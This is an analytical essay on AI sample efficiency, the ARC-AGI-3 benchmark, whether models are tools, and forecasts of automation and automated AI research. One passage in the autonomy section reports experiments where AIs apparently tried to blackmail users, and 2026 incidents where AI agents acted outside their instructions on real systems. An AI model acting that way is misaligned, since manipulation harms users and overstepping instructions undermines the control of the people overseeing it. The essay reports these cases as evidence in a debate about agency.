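The model also makes every attempt in a group with the same parameters and without seeing how the others went, so it can't learn from one to the next. Afterwards the checker often marks each attempt only right or wrong, while a student can compare her work with a solution and find the line where she went wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong post about sample efficiency similarly argues that people can look for the particular information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes. The model therefore needs many attempts partly because it gets so little information from each one. But a student who has only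 the answers at the back of the book still rarely needs 32 tries, because she checks her own working between them.

### Driving and frozen skills

Byrnes's driving example is also about the extra experience a trained system needs to learn a new skill, because he gives the machine 18 years of general experience first. He argues that no known algorithm could then learn to drive in 30 hours. His evidence is that nobody has done this, although it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He also rejects the replies that such a system would be too big for a car's computer or too expensive to run. The post's author concedes that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how a machine can keep learning from new experience in a way that transfers. But he doubts that teaching a machine to drive this way would have been so much easier, partly because of the size of the computer.

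Even if Byrnes is right, the example is weak evidence about language models, because machines could be slow to learn to steer and still quick to learn things they can read. Patel's example of robot arms is weak evidence for the same reason. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach AI systems complex, open-ended work.

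Yarrow Bouchard makes a broader argument in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 EA Forum post originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence". Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated human games and then played against itself for 60,000 years of game time, according to Bouchard, or 13,300 years, according to the LessWrong post. Bouchard assumes, very generously, that a professional has played for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, a total of 23 years. On that assumption, AlphaStar needed about 2,600 times as much practice by Bouchard's figure, or about 580 times as much by the LessWrong post's.

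Bouchard also argues that having a skill includes being able to adapt it. StarCraft tactics keep changing, and a professional who loses to a strange new strategy will work out an answer over the next few games. AlphaStar's parameters stayed fixed while it played. Some top players have guessed that its win rate levelled off because the league was so small that opponents met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. Bouchard expects a human would lose to it over five games in one sitting but win over a hundred games in a month.

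This is a good objection to calling AlphaStar generally intelligent, though the story about its win rate is anecdotal. But a language model can read a warning about an opponent's new tactic, which AlphaStar couldn't do. Bouchard's claim that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field also looks outdated. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in graph theory.

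### Learning from a single reading

Suppose a user tells a model that a ⊕ b means 2a + b and asks for 3 ⊕ (4 ⊕ 1). The model has to work out that 4 ⊕ 1 is 9 and that 3 ⊕ 9 is 15. A frontier model can do this after reading the definition once, even if nobody has used the symbol that way before. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do the same on a larger scale when they read functions in a company's private software that were not in the model's training data and write new code that calls them correctly.

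These cases contradict Patel's example fairly directly. A programmer can invent a small language, paste its manual into a prompt and get working programs back the same day, without paying any experts. But the new language will probably have loops, variables and functions, which also appear in millions of programs in the model's training data. An experienced human programmer has the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but it shows little about how either would learn something that isn't built from familiar parts.

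OpenAI gives the example of Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data cutoff. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, showed the model beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges. The model can't have memorised the challenge, but the game is a sequel, and players had written about the original for years.

Learning in the prompt lasts only for the session, so the user has to define ⊕ again the next day. Restating one line of notation is easy, but restating everything an employee picks up in a year is much harder, such as which clients complain about what and which files nobody dares to change.

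OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much a model can lose even within one task. The official test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older context instead of cutting it off, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

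Continual learning, in which a model permanently takes in new skills as it works, would remove this limit. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which happens when adjusting a network's parameters for new material overwrites what they stored before. Companies also serve the same model to many customers, so they would have to prevent it from learning one customer's secrets and revealing them to another.

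Researchers can change a model's parameters during a task. In test-time training, a program slightly adjusts them using the few examples that come with a puzzle. It helped the best entry in the 2024 ARC Prize competition score 53.5 per cent on the first ARC benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the next year's winner scored 24 per cent on the harder second benchmark for 20 cents a puzzle, also with the help of test-time training. These programs adapt to one small puzzle at a time, which is much less than learning the skills a person builds up over a career. For longer tasks, the frontier models of 2026 mostly rely on notes, summaries and saved reasoning.

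### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct attempt to measure how efficiently a trained model learns something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal.

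Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows the player how things move, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers allowed only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects persisting, bouncing and chasing each other. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

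ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of actions the model took with the median for people who finished that level:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level, a model that takes 20 scores 25 per cent on it and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. A model can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by using fewer actions than people do. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth is worth 5/15. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. If it took twice as many actions as people on those three levels, it would score 10 per cent. A score of 30 per cent therefore doesn't mean the model solved 30 per cent of the games.

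The formula counts only actions in the game, so there is no limit on how long a model can think between moves. Like Chollet's formula, it measures how much experience the learner needs and leaves out computing power.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. The private games are harder, so the average there is probably lower.

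### From half a per cent to nearly full marks

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features. For OpenAI, this means keeping the hidden reasoning and using compaction.

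| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The March score, the best when the benchmark was released, comes from the April revision of ARC Prize's paper. The result for Claude Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and covers only the High reasoning setting, because there was no time to test the others. The October and November results for the Provider Adapter are from ARC Prize's leaderboard, and those for the Standard harness are from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the year's results.

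Many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that these scores come from different tests. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, is still very large for less than two months.

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's position that official scores should use one setup, without provider-specific settings, so that companies can be compared fairly. That makes sense for ranking companies, but the Provider Adapter seems the better test of how well a model learns, because it lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the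 next, as people in the study did.

The most important result for the marginal-cost argument is the number of actions Astra needed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. Instead, it found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as a person once they understand how a game works.

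The comparison calls for some caution. ARC Prize paid its testers for their time, plus $5 for each game they completed, so they earned nothing extra by saving moves. They also had no scratch pad, while Astra wrote itself notes in a compact algebraic shorthand, such as the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a set of coloured mechanisms. But the models didn't know how they would be scored either, and the testers would have had to play very carelessly to account for a twofold difference.

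People are still cheaper than Astra. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, and its best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. The testers received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus any bonus. ARC Prize estimated that the electricity a brain would use costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra learned the games from less experience than people needed but used far more resources.

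### Whether similar games were in the training data

If OpenAI had already trained Astra on thousands of similar games, its result would be weaker evidence of efficient learning. ARC Prize's post doesn't discuss that possibility, and nobody outside OpenAI can rule it out.

ARC Prize hides its test set so that models can't memorise individual games, but a developer can still train a model on games of the same general type. In its paper on the benchmark, ARC Prize says it believes this happened, by accident or design, with the two earlier versions, which used static puzzles. A developer can have a model write and solve millions of new puzzles, then check the answers with a program and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code ARC puzzles use, although the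 prompt hadn't mentioned it.

A developer could do the same with ARC-AGI-3. The games suit reinforcement learning well because they are quick to simulate and a program can check whether the player has won. ARC Prize gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones to make such training less useful. In its early tests, special preparation didn't carry over well. With a harness built by researchers who had seen some of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and zero on another game.

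Later results suggest that preparation can carry over much further. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56 per cent on hidden games. In July ARC Prize had given the same team a prize for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. Teams in this competition build systems for ARC-AGI-3 that must run offline. If a small team can do this well by preparing for one type of game, a frontier company could too, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model would learn other things just as quickly.

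There is also evidence that models had the ability before they practised. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of coloured grids. On these versions, the researchers did not find that people needed fewer steps than the models, as they had on the originals. They tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored only 0.40 per cent on the original benchmark. So difficulty reading the grids was probably a large part of the reason for the very low scores in March, and some of the later improvement may have come from handling grids better. The researchers call their five games only a crude guide, and the public games they imitated are easier than the private ones.

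Other models' scores fit either explanation. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 per cent on the first ARC benchmark, 78.1 on the second and 5.81 on the third. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5, 81.7 and 2.55. These models may have had plenty of practice with the older puzzles and little with the new games, or they may be too weak to explore a game and keep track of a plan over hundreds of moves.

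### What ARC Prize concluded

On the day Astra was released, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called it a step change in "how efficiently it learns" to solve new environments, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize still says that Astra is not AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite end, unlike most of the world. Chollet reviewed the post before publication.

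This is consistent with the definition ARC Prize had used from the start, which requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Learning one type of game efficiently isn't enough. But ARC Prize's April paper made a stronger claim, that AI reasoning is tied to what a model knows about a field while human reasoning is not. That contrast now looks overstated, because Astra worked out rules that nobody had told it, and people also reason worse about fields they know nothing about.

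Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Developers will find a new benchmark hard to train for until they have seen enough of it to build their own versions.

### How to tell cheap learning from bought skill

OpenAI could test the two explanations by training a copy of Astra without any grid games or puzzles and having it play ARC-AGI-3. If the copy still scored close to 99.9 per cent, it would have learned the games with little practice while playing them. If it scored only a few per cent, most of Astra's skill would have come from earlier practice. Outsiders can't run this experiment, but they can design games that are less and less like the ARC format and give them to both people and models. If the models' scores fell sharply while people's stayed the same, that would also suggest that the models' skill came from earlier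 practice.

Practice on similar games can teach a model how to explore, just as someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games will learn the next one faster. Whether a model improves during a game is therefore less informative than how far that ability carries over. A more demanding test would be a job whose methods people invented after the model's training ended. The model and some new employees would get the same manual and the same week of supervised practice. If the model matched the employees, and could still do the work a month later after the procedures had changed, without new training data from its developer, it would have learned efficiently in the sense that Patel and Bouchard care about.

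Developers could also test Patel's argument by counting the expert examples they used to teach a model each legal speciality in turn. In the formula F + nm from the first section, he treats m, the cost of one more skill, as staying high however many skills the model already has. If he is right, a tenth speciality should take about as many examples as the first to reach the same reliability. If it takes a tenth as many, earlier training is reducing the number of examples needed for later skills.

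## Whether the models are tools, and whose intelligence they show

Even if a model learned new skills as efficiently as a person does, it could still be a tool, and the intelligence in its answers could still belong to people rather than the model. These objections are about where a model's abilities come from and who uses them, so we can't answer them directly with test scores.

### What "tool" can mean

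Someone who calls a language model "just a tool" may mean that it serves other people's ends, that it acts only when somebody sets it to work, or that it has no understanding of its own. A pocket calculator fits all three descriptions, which is probably why people tend to treat them as one, but other things fit only some of them.

| | Serves other people's ends | Acts only when someone sets it to work | Has no understanding |
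|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | yes | yes | yes |
| Smoke alarm | yes | no | yes |
| Tax adviser | yes | no | no |
| Oracle that only answers | yes | yes | no |

Whether something acts unprompted or works for others doesn't settle whether it understands. A smoke alarm goes off without anyone pressing a button, but it doesn't understand what a fire is. A tax adviser works for her clients and may ring one of them unprompted when the law changes, and she has to understand tax to be useful. An oracle may never speak first, but if she can work out and explain the answer to a question nobody has asked before, it would be odd to say that she understands nothing.

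A model is used as a tool and runs only when prompted, but this doesn't show that it lacks understanding. Critics who say it does lack understanding need a separate argument, and the best arguments start from the people whose knowledge went into the model.

### Models as libraries and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare the models with print, markets and library catalogues. They argue that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents.

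Cultural technologies, such as writing and internet search, let people use information that others have created. Social technologies, such as markets and bureaucracies, reduce a mass of detail to summaries people can act on. A baker who sees the price of flour go up can order less without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a strike. Farrell and colleagues similarly regard a language model as an imperfect summary of a huge body of human writing. Users can also rework what it summarises, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors.

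Their main example is a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. They say this person is really dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, adds in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that someone who asks a model how to clean up a data file is dealing with the people who used to answer such questions on the website Stack Overflow.

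Shalizi strengthens the argument with a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. For Barzun, intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with that person unless they record it. Intellect is intelligence that a community has stored in symbols, methods and habits. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Charlemagne, though intelligent, never learned it. Shalizi thinks the models have picked up nearly all the formulas and templates of written culture, and therefore give people access to stored intellect rather than live intelligence.

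Farrell and colleagues also think that AI systems lack abilities that people and other animals have. People and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. Cultural technologies pass on what such minds produce, and would have nothing to pass on without them. The group see no reason in principle why an artificial system could never have these abilities, since brains have them, but in 2025 they considered all existing systems very far from having them.

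This is a good account of what the models do for society. It doesn't by itself show that they lack intelligence, because something can pass on other people's knowledge and also have a mind. A history teacher gives her pupils access to what thousands of dead people wrote, and this isn't evidence against her intelligence. The argument therefore depends on the claim that language models can't build and revise models of the world.

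That claim looks weaker than it did in 2025. Farrell and colleagues wrote that the models "simply sample and generate text and images". GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games by experimenting, although it may have been trained on similar ones. A player who guesses how a game works, then tests and changes that guess, is building and revising a model of a world, though a very simple one.

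Shalizi's view of the models as stored intellect also depends on how developers train them. He points out that training aims to reproduce the distribution of text people have written, which is true of pretraining. In a footnote, he acknowledges that developers can aim at a different distribution, and that training on human ratings does so to some extent. Training with checkable answers moves further from the distribution of human text. If a model has to find the original price of a discounted coat, the checker rewards the right answer even if people have rarely written out the reasoning that led to it. After enough of this training, a model is no longer only a summary of what people wrote, though it may have learned most of its methods from them.

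In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This claim is easier to defend than the one about building models of the world, because a system can be good at discovering rules without having motives.

### Models as other people's work

In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues that AI grew out of the way people organise work much more than out of attempts to imitate the brain.

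One of Pasquinelli's examples is from the late eighteenth century, when Gaspard de Prony had to produce long tables of logarithms for revolutionary France. De Prony divided the calculation among three groups of clerks. Charles Babbage later used the same principle to design the Difference Engine, a forerunner of the modern computer. Pasquinelli thinks automation generally begins with workers finding a way to do a job together, which engineers then copy.

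If Pasquinelli is right, AI's successes are evidence of how intelligent the workers were. Few people in the twentieth century would have called a lorry driver a cognitive worker, but engineers trying to build self-driving cars found that a driver constantly makes small decisions, following both written rules and unwritten local ones. In *The Eye of the Master*'s final chapter, which e-flux reprinted as *The Automation of General Intelligence* (2023), Pasquinelli applies the idea to large models. He considers them the closest anyone has come to mechanising the "general intellect", Marx's term for a society's shared knowledge. In his own summary of the book, he calls AI "the automation of labour at the highest degree, not intelligence per se".

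Kate Crawford reaches a similar conclusion in *Atlas of AI* (2021), writing that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". She describes it as made from natural resources, fuel, human labour and much else, and adds that AI systems can't discern anything without extensive training, or rules and rewards set by people. In a 2021 interview with MIT Technology Review, she traced AI to "human bodies laboring" and to everything that people make, say and photograph.

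Crawford is clearly right that the models depend on an enormous amount of human work, but that dependence can't show that they aren't intelligent. Radiologists also need years of training, much of it on scans that other doctors have already interpreted, before they can tell a tumour from a harmless shadow.

Her better argument, which the Society for the History of Technology's *Sally Hacker Prize 2022* (2022) summarises, is that intelligence is not a natural, abstract thing outside history. Pasquinelli traces the notion of general intelligence to tests that psychologists devised to measure and rank people, and says that the statistics behind those tests influenced the perceptron, an early neural network. This history is a good reason to ask whom a measure of intelligence serves. It doesn't separate machines from people, though, because if intelligence always depends on a social setting, human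 intelligence does too.

Pasquinelli's history also has gaps. *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master* (2024) objects that the book doesn't show concretely how working relationships drove the technology. In *Vectors for Workers* (2025), Pasquinelli treats the labour theory as one of four kinds of theory of automation, alongside others that stress social conflict, measurement or profit. When Caffoni asked him in *Models of Hand and Head* what the book fails to capture, he answered that the book misses any act of invention and creation.

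That is a serious omission if the question is whose intelligence a machine shows. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, so it drew on its engineers' work but not on any chess player's skill. The labour theory explains a model that drafts tenancy agreements much better than it explains AlphaZero. Language models trained by reinforcement learning are between the two. For instance, a doctor may have written the rubric, while the model found the answer that satisfied it.

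### The student's teachers

A student also learns from teachers and books, but people still give her credit for the problems she solves. If she uses calculus to work out which shape of can needs the least metal, she gets credit for the solution even though Newton and Leibniz get credit for calculus. Farrell's group and Pasquinelli may be right about where a model's methods came from, but that leaves open who or what deserves credit for applying them.

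It also leaves open what the authors and annotators deserve. A publisher owes a textbook's author royalties whether or not the students who read it are clever, and there can likewise be a strong case for paying the people behind the data even if the models are intelligent. Whether a model deserves praise is also a separate question from whether it is intelligent, because people admire a student partly for her effort rather than her ability, and admiring a machine for effort may make no sense.

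The two cases would differ if the model only copied. When a student hands in an essay she found online, the intelligence in it is the author's. Block's imaginary machine copies every reply, because its programmers thought of them all in advance. A model that produces a standard cover letter does nearly the same. But a model has room to store only a fraction of its training text, and when Ruis and colleagues traced the documents behind simple calculations, they mostly found explanations of the method rather than the answers. In those cases the model looks more like the student with the can.

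Shalizi uses a story to show why writing the rules is different from producing the result. In January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to run their theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist, but their computer hadn't arrived. They wrote the parts of the program on cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one routine or supplied one piece of memory when called on, and together they proved the theorems. Nobody holding a card needed to follow the proof, and the youngest child was nine. Newell and Simon deserve credit for the procedure. But unlike Block's programmers, they hadn't thought of each step in advance, because they had written general rules for finding proofs.

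Help during the work matters as well. A student who can pass only while her tutor frames each question, checks each step and points out her mistakes hasn't shown that she can do the work. Farrell and colleagues note that users bring their own knowledge and ingenuity to their prompts. A mathematician deserves much of the credit for a proof if she spent a week steering the model and threw away nine of its ten attempts, but much less if she typed in the problem once and got a correct proof back. The division of credit can therefore be different for every answer.

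A good student can also tell when her teachers are wrong. If a formula in her textbook gives a negative length, she suspects a misprint. Farrell and colleagues hold that the models have no conception of truth and falsity, which would be an important difference. Researchers could test this by giving a model a manual with a deliberate error and the equipment to check it. A model that kept following the manual's instructions after its own measurements contradicted them would be relying on its sources in a way a competent student doesn't.

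Barzun's distinction suggests a harder test. He wrote that if a society's stored intellect were destroyed, only people with intelligence could rebuild it. Developers could remove every mention of a known technique from the training data, then see whether the model reinvents the technique when a problem requires it. Hardly any student would reinvent calculus, so a model's failure to do so would be weak evidence that it lacks intelligence. A fair test would use a technique that one educated person could plausibly work out alone.

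A student who needed a hundred tutors but can now do the work unaided still gets the credit for it. Likewise, once an examiner has ruled out copying, the size of a model's training set is no reason to credit somebody else with its work.

### Whether intelligence requires autonomy

Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that current systems are "powerful and increasingly useful tools" but lack the "flexible, self-directed competence" that general intelligence requires. They say the models have no persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend heavily on people to define their tasks, judge the results and correct mistakes.

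In a passage that Will Conner quotes at Daily Nous, Chen's group agree that the models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only after a user has set them a task. But they hold that "intelligence does not require autonomy", which is the point of their comparison with the Oracle of Delphi. They think people confuse the two because humans have both. They also think autonomy matters for moral responsibility, and Johnson reports that they see the growing autonomy of AI systems as making responsible design and governance urgent.

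The oracle example is a good reply to critics who think an intelligent system must act without being prompted. But it doesn't address Conner's worry that general intelligence may require forming new goals and adapting while pursuing them. If someone asked the oracle how to cure a disease, she would have to decide what to find out first and change course when an idea failed. A system that needed a person to make those decisions would be missing something important, even if it didn't need to start conversations itself.

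Researchers can measure how much steering the models need. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra had to work out what counted as winning and then plan how to get there. Somebody had given it the overall task of playing, but the human testers had been given that task too. This is evidence that a model can form intermediate goals in an unfamiliar situation, at least in a small game with a definite end. A months-long project whose aims change along the way is a much harder test of the same ability.

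Another reader at Daily Nous asked whether experiments in which AIs had apparently tried to blackmail their users showed real agency. A commenter replied that the chatbots had only produced the kind of text their instructions invited, and had never, for instance, ignored the user and tried to inject code into the systems they ran on.

That reply is now out of date, because in several incidents in 2026 AI agents acted outside their instructions on real computer systems. Although people had started the agents, the incidents are evidence against the idea that a model acts only as somebody directs it. They don't show that the agents had ends of their own, since an agent can go too far in pursuing an assigned task. They also don't settle whether the agents understood what they were doing, because a computer worm can spread much further than its author intended without understanding anything.

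## What each view predicts about automation

The two main interpretations of the data, compute and human labour behind language models lead to different forecasts about which jobs the models can do and at what price. An employer deciding whether to use a model cares more about these questions than about who deserves credit for its abilities.

If developers buy skills one at a time, automation should follow the supply of expert data and checkable tasks. Developers should automate common work first, because examples are plentiful and many customers will pay for the same skill. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says developers can easily bring common tasks "into distribution", meaning they train the model on so many similar cases that little about the work is new to it. Jobs full of unfamiliar problems should take longest to automate.

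If the models learn generally, each new field should need less data and labour than the one before. Suppose the first field costs $50 million. A hundred fields at that price would cost $5 billion. If each field cost 10 per cent less than the last, all hundred would cost about $500 million, and the hundredth only about $1,500. Rare jobs would then be almost as cheap to automate as common ones.

Both readings predict early success in programming, which has plentiful examples, checkable results and high wages, so success there isn't evidence for one over the other. Neither are usage figures. In a January 2026 study of how people use Claude, Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks, out of more than 3,000, made up 24 per cent of the conversations it sampled. The first reading predicts this concentration, but it could also occur with a model that could learn anything, because people would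 still bring it their most common work.

### Spreading the cost of training

Amortisation means spreading one outlay over all the later use it makes possible. If a developer spends $50 million on expert data and computing to teach a model a skill, and customers then use the skill for 100 million tasks, the training adds 50 cents to the cost of each task. In general,

cost per task = m ÷ u + r,

where m is the cost of adding the skill, u is the number of tasks and r is the cost of running the model once. If r is $1, each task costs $1.50. A person who earns $30 an hour and needs half an hour for the task costs $15, so the developer's outlay pays off after 50 million ÷ (15 − 1), or about 3.6 million tasks.

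Nobody can spread a person's training this way. Patel imagines someone with a learning disability who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, before becoming a competent developer. Training this person would make no sense, because it would take most of a lifetime and they could then work on only one project at a time. A model that learns just as badly can still be worth training, because many copies of it can work at once.

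Estimates of m can easily be too low. The $50 million might cover only the computing for the run that worked. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, such runs took about 10 to 23 per cent of the spending on research computing. If the same share applied here, the full cost would be between about $220 million and $520 million, or $2.20 to $5.20 a task. That is still well below $15. But a rival who copies the skill can charge less, so the first developer may lose money even if the automation goes ahead.

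### When a person is still cheaper

The table uses the same running cost of $1 and human cost of $15. It assumes the developer has to pay the full training cost again whenever the work changes.

| Kind of work | Training cost | Tasks before retraining | Model's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and stable | $50 million | 100 million | $1.50 |
| Common, but ten times as costly to learn | $500 million | 100 million | $6 |
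| Common, but a hundred times as costly to learn | $5 billion | 100 million | $51 |
| Rare | $50 million | 20,000 | $2,501 |
| 5 million tasks a year, stable for ten years | $50 million | 50 million | $2 |
| 5 million tasks a year, new rules every three months | $50 million | 1.25 million | $41 |

Inefficient learning therefore protects rare tasks and work that keeps changing from automation, but it protects common, stable work only if the inefficiency is extreme. The speed of retraining matters as well as its price. If retraining takes four months and the rules change every three, the model will always be out of date, however much the developer spends.

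The LessWrong post on sample efficiency claims that jobs could still be automated rapidly even if models always remained a hundred times less data-efficient than people, because each extra copy of a trained model costs only the compute needed to run it. The table suggests that this is true if enough people need the work. A $5 billion outlay makes the model more expensive than the worker when spread over 100 million tasks, but over 10 billion tasks it again adds only 50 cents to each.

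The post makes an exception for work that both costs more to automate than it pays in wages and changes faster than developers can retrain a model, but either condition alone seems to be enough. For example, a rare task that never changes will stay with a person if training a model to do it costs more than the wages it would save.

The author also notes that people could lose this protection if models could learn such work from a few examples in the prompt. A firm could then give the model a manual and pay almost nothing for training, however rare the task. The forecast for unusual jobs therefore depends mostly on how well in-context learning works on unfamiliar tasks.

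### Three forecasts

Patel counts software engineering among the jobs that involve daily problems far from the training data, although many people expect it to be automated first. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than today, largely because AI complements their work. Even if AI took over 60 per cent of the work on each project, demand for engineers would rise if cheaper software led customers to order more than two and a half times as many projects.

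The result of this bet would be weak evidence about how models learn, because it would also depend on demand for software. Demand might rise sharply because the models had become good general learners, or fall in a recession. A better test of Patel's view would be which tasks the remaining engineers do. If he is right, they should mostly be working on unfamiliar problems.

Yarrow Bouchard, whose conclusion the LessWrong post disputes, takes the gap in learning efficiency as a sign that artificial general intelligence is far off, and puts the chance of it by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. On this view, more scale can't make up for slow learning when the data doesn't exist. For example, almost all psychotherapy sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, and companies negotiate important deals in private.

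The missing recordings are an obstacle, but developers can pay therapists to write examples, as they already pay doctors. Bouchard's forecast of less than one in a thousand is harder to justify, because it requires near certainty that nobody will find a much more efficient way to learn within about six years. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that someone could invent such a method at any time, and that large companies might scale it up within a year. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers became central to training every frontier model during 2025.

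Bouchard and the LessWrong author could both be right, because one is forecasting general intelligence and the other jobs. Models could take over a large share of office work while learning far too slowly to count as generally intelligent.

### Automating AI research first

According to Patel, developers plan to handle the jobs they can't train models for in advance by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. Developers can buy skill in machine-learning research, and if the plan worked, they would not have to buy the other skills.

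Bouchard thinks that research changes more than almost any other occupation, and that an inefficient learner therefore can't do it. But today's models are unusually well suited to parts of the search for better learning methods. For example, a benchmark can fix the training text at 100 million tokens and score each method by its prediction error. An agent can then try to lower that error as many times as its budget allows, though a method that does well on a small model may fail on a large one.

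In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Finding a new way to learn is not a well-defined task, so Patel's plan requires something closer to the automated researcher than to the intern.

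Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that, by Anthropic's figures from the same month, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that companies have no standard way to measure this, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

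OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its agents finish research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may be due to researchers delegating different tasks.

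The agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 29 per cent of those that involved building environments for training and evaluation, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures. As long as agents build environments badly, developers can't easily replace the environments they buy from people with agent-built ones.

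The plan also needs new ideas, and a more data-efficient method would probably have to start with pretraining. Researchers who worked on pretraining credited people with all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra, but said they developed some of the ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Infobae reports that one of them credited Codex with key insights, and that another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. This evidence is limited and comes from interviews at a company with an interest in the answer, but it suggests that models are contributing to the kind of research the plan requires.

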